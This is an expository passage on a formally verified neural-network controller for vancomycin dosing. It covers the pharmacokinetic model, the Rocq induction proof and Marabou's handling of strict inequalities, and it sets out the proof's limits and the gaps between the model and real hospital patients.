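The largest proof so far that uses Vehicle is about 1,200 lines of Rocq and concerns a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Daggitt and colleagues describe the proof, as does *Vancomycert*. Too much of the drug can damage the kidneys, and too little lets the infection continue. A network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons chooses each dose from the patient's blood concentration of the drug, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

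The patient model treats the body as a single container of volume V. A dose D enters the blood at a rate set by a constant kₐ and leaves it at a rate set by kₑ. After t units of time, it contributes the concentration

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

which rises to a peak and then falls. The total concentration is the sum over all doses. *Vancomycert* calls this sum an overestimate, on the grounds that the body removes more drug when the total is higher. In this model the sum is exact, because the drug leaves at a rate proportional to its concentration.

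The network must keep the current concentration plus the new dose's peak at or below the safe limit. The generated Rocq file sets kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10 and a limit of 30, so a dose peaks at 0.0415 times its size. At a concentration of 12, the network may therefore give a dose of at most about 433.

The induction is over doses. The time between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to peak, so when a new dose is due, the contributions of all earlier ones are falling. If their total at that moment is c, it stays at or below c, and the new dose adds at most the limit minus c. The total therefore stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies. The proof works for any positive kₐ, kₑ and V with kₐ ≠ kₑ, so a new patient requires only a new check of the network.

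Marabou can't handle strict inequalities, so it can't directly prove that a value is at most 30, which would require searching for a case where the value is strictly greater than 30. The final condition therefore requires the value to be strictly below 30, which no positive dose can satisfy when the concentration is already 30. For concentrations in the top 1 percent of the range, the network instead has to return a dose below 0.001, which the proof counts as zero. This rules out some safe doses. At a concentration of 29.8, a dose of 4 would raise the concentration to a safe peak of about 29.97, but a network that gave this dose would fail the check.

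The theorem rules out only overdoses, so a network that always returned a tiny dose would pass. Nobody has evaluated how well the actual network treats an infection. Its training data came from simulations of 50 patients, and the authors say they trained it to show that training can produce a network that meets the condition.

Several assumptions also separate the model from a hospital patient:

- Marabou checked the network for white cell counts from 7.5 to 20 thousand per microlitre and temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C. Many healthy people have lower counts, so a patient who recovers can leave the range that the proof covers.
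- The constants stay fixed during treatment. If the kidneys begin to fail and kₑ falls by half, the same dose peaks about 32 percent higher.
- By the printed definitions, drug already in the blood at the start affects the first dose but is missing from the total. The same induction would work with it included, because the leftover drug only decreases.
- The model describes a swallowed dose. For severe infections, hospitals give vancomycin into a vein, because the gut absorbs very little of it.

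Doses are two units of time apart, and with the constants in the generated file, less than 1 percent of a dose's peak remains when the next dose is due. The drug therefore hardly accumulates in this example, although accumulation over many doses is the main reason to want a proof without a time limit.
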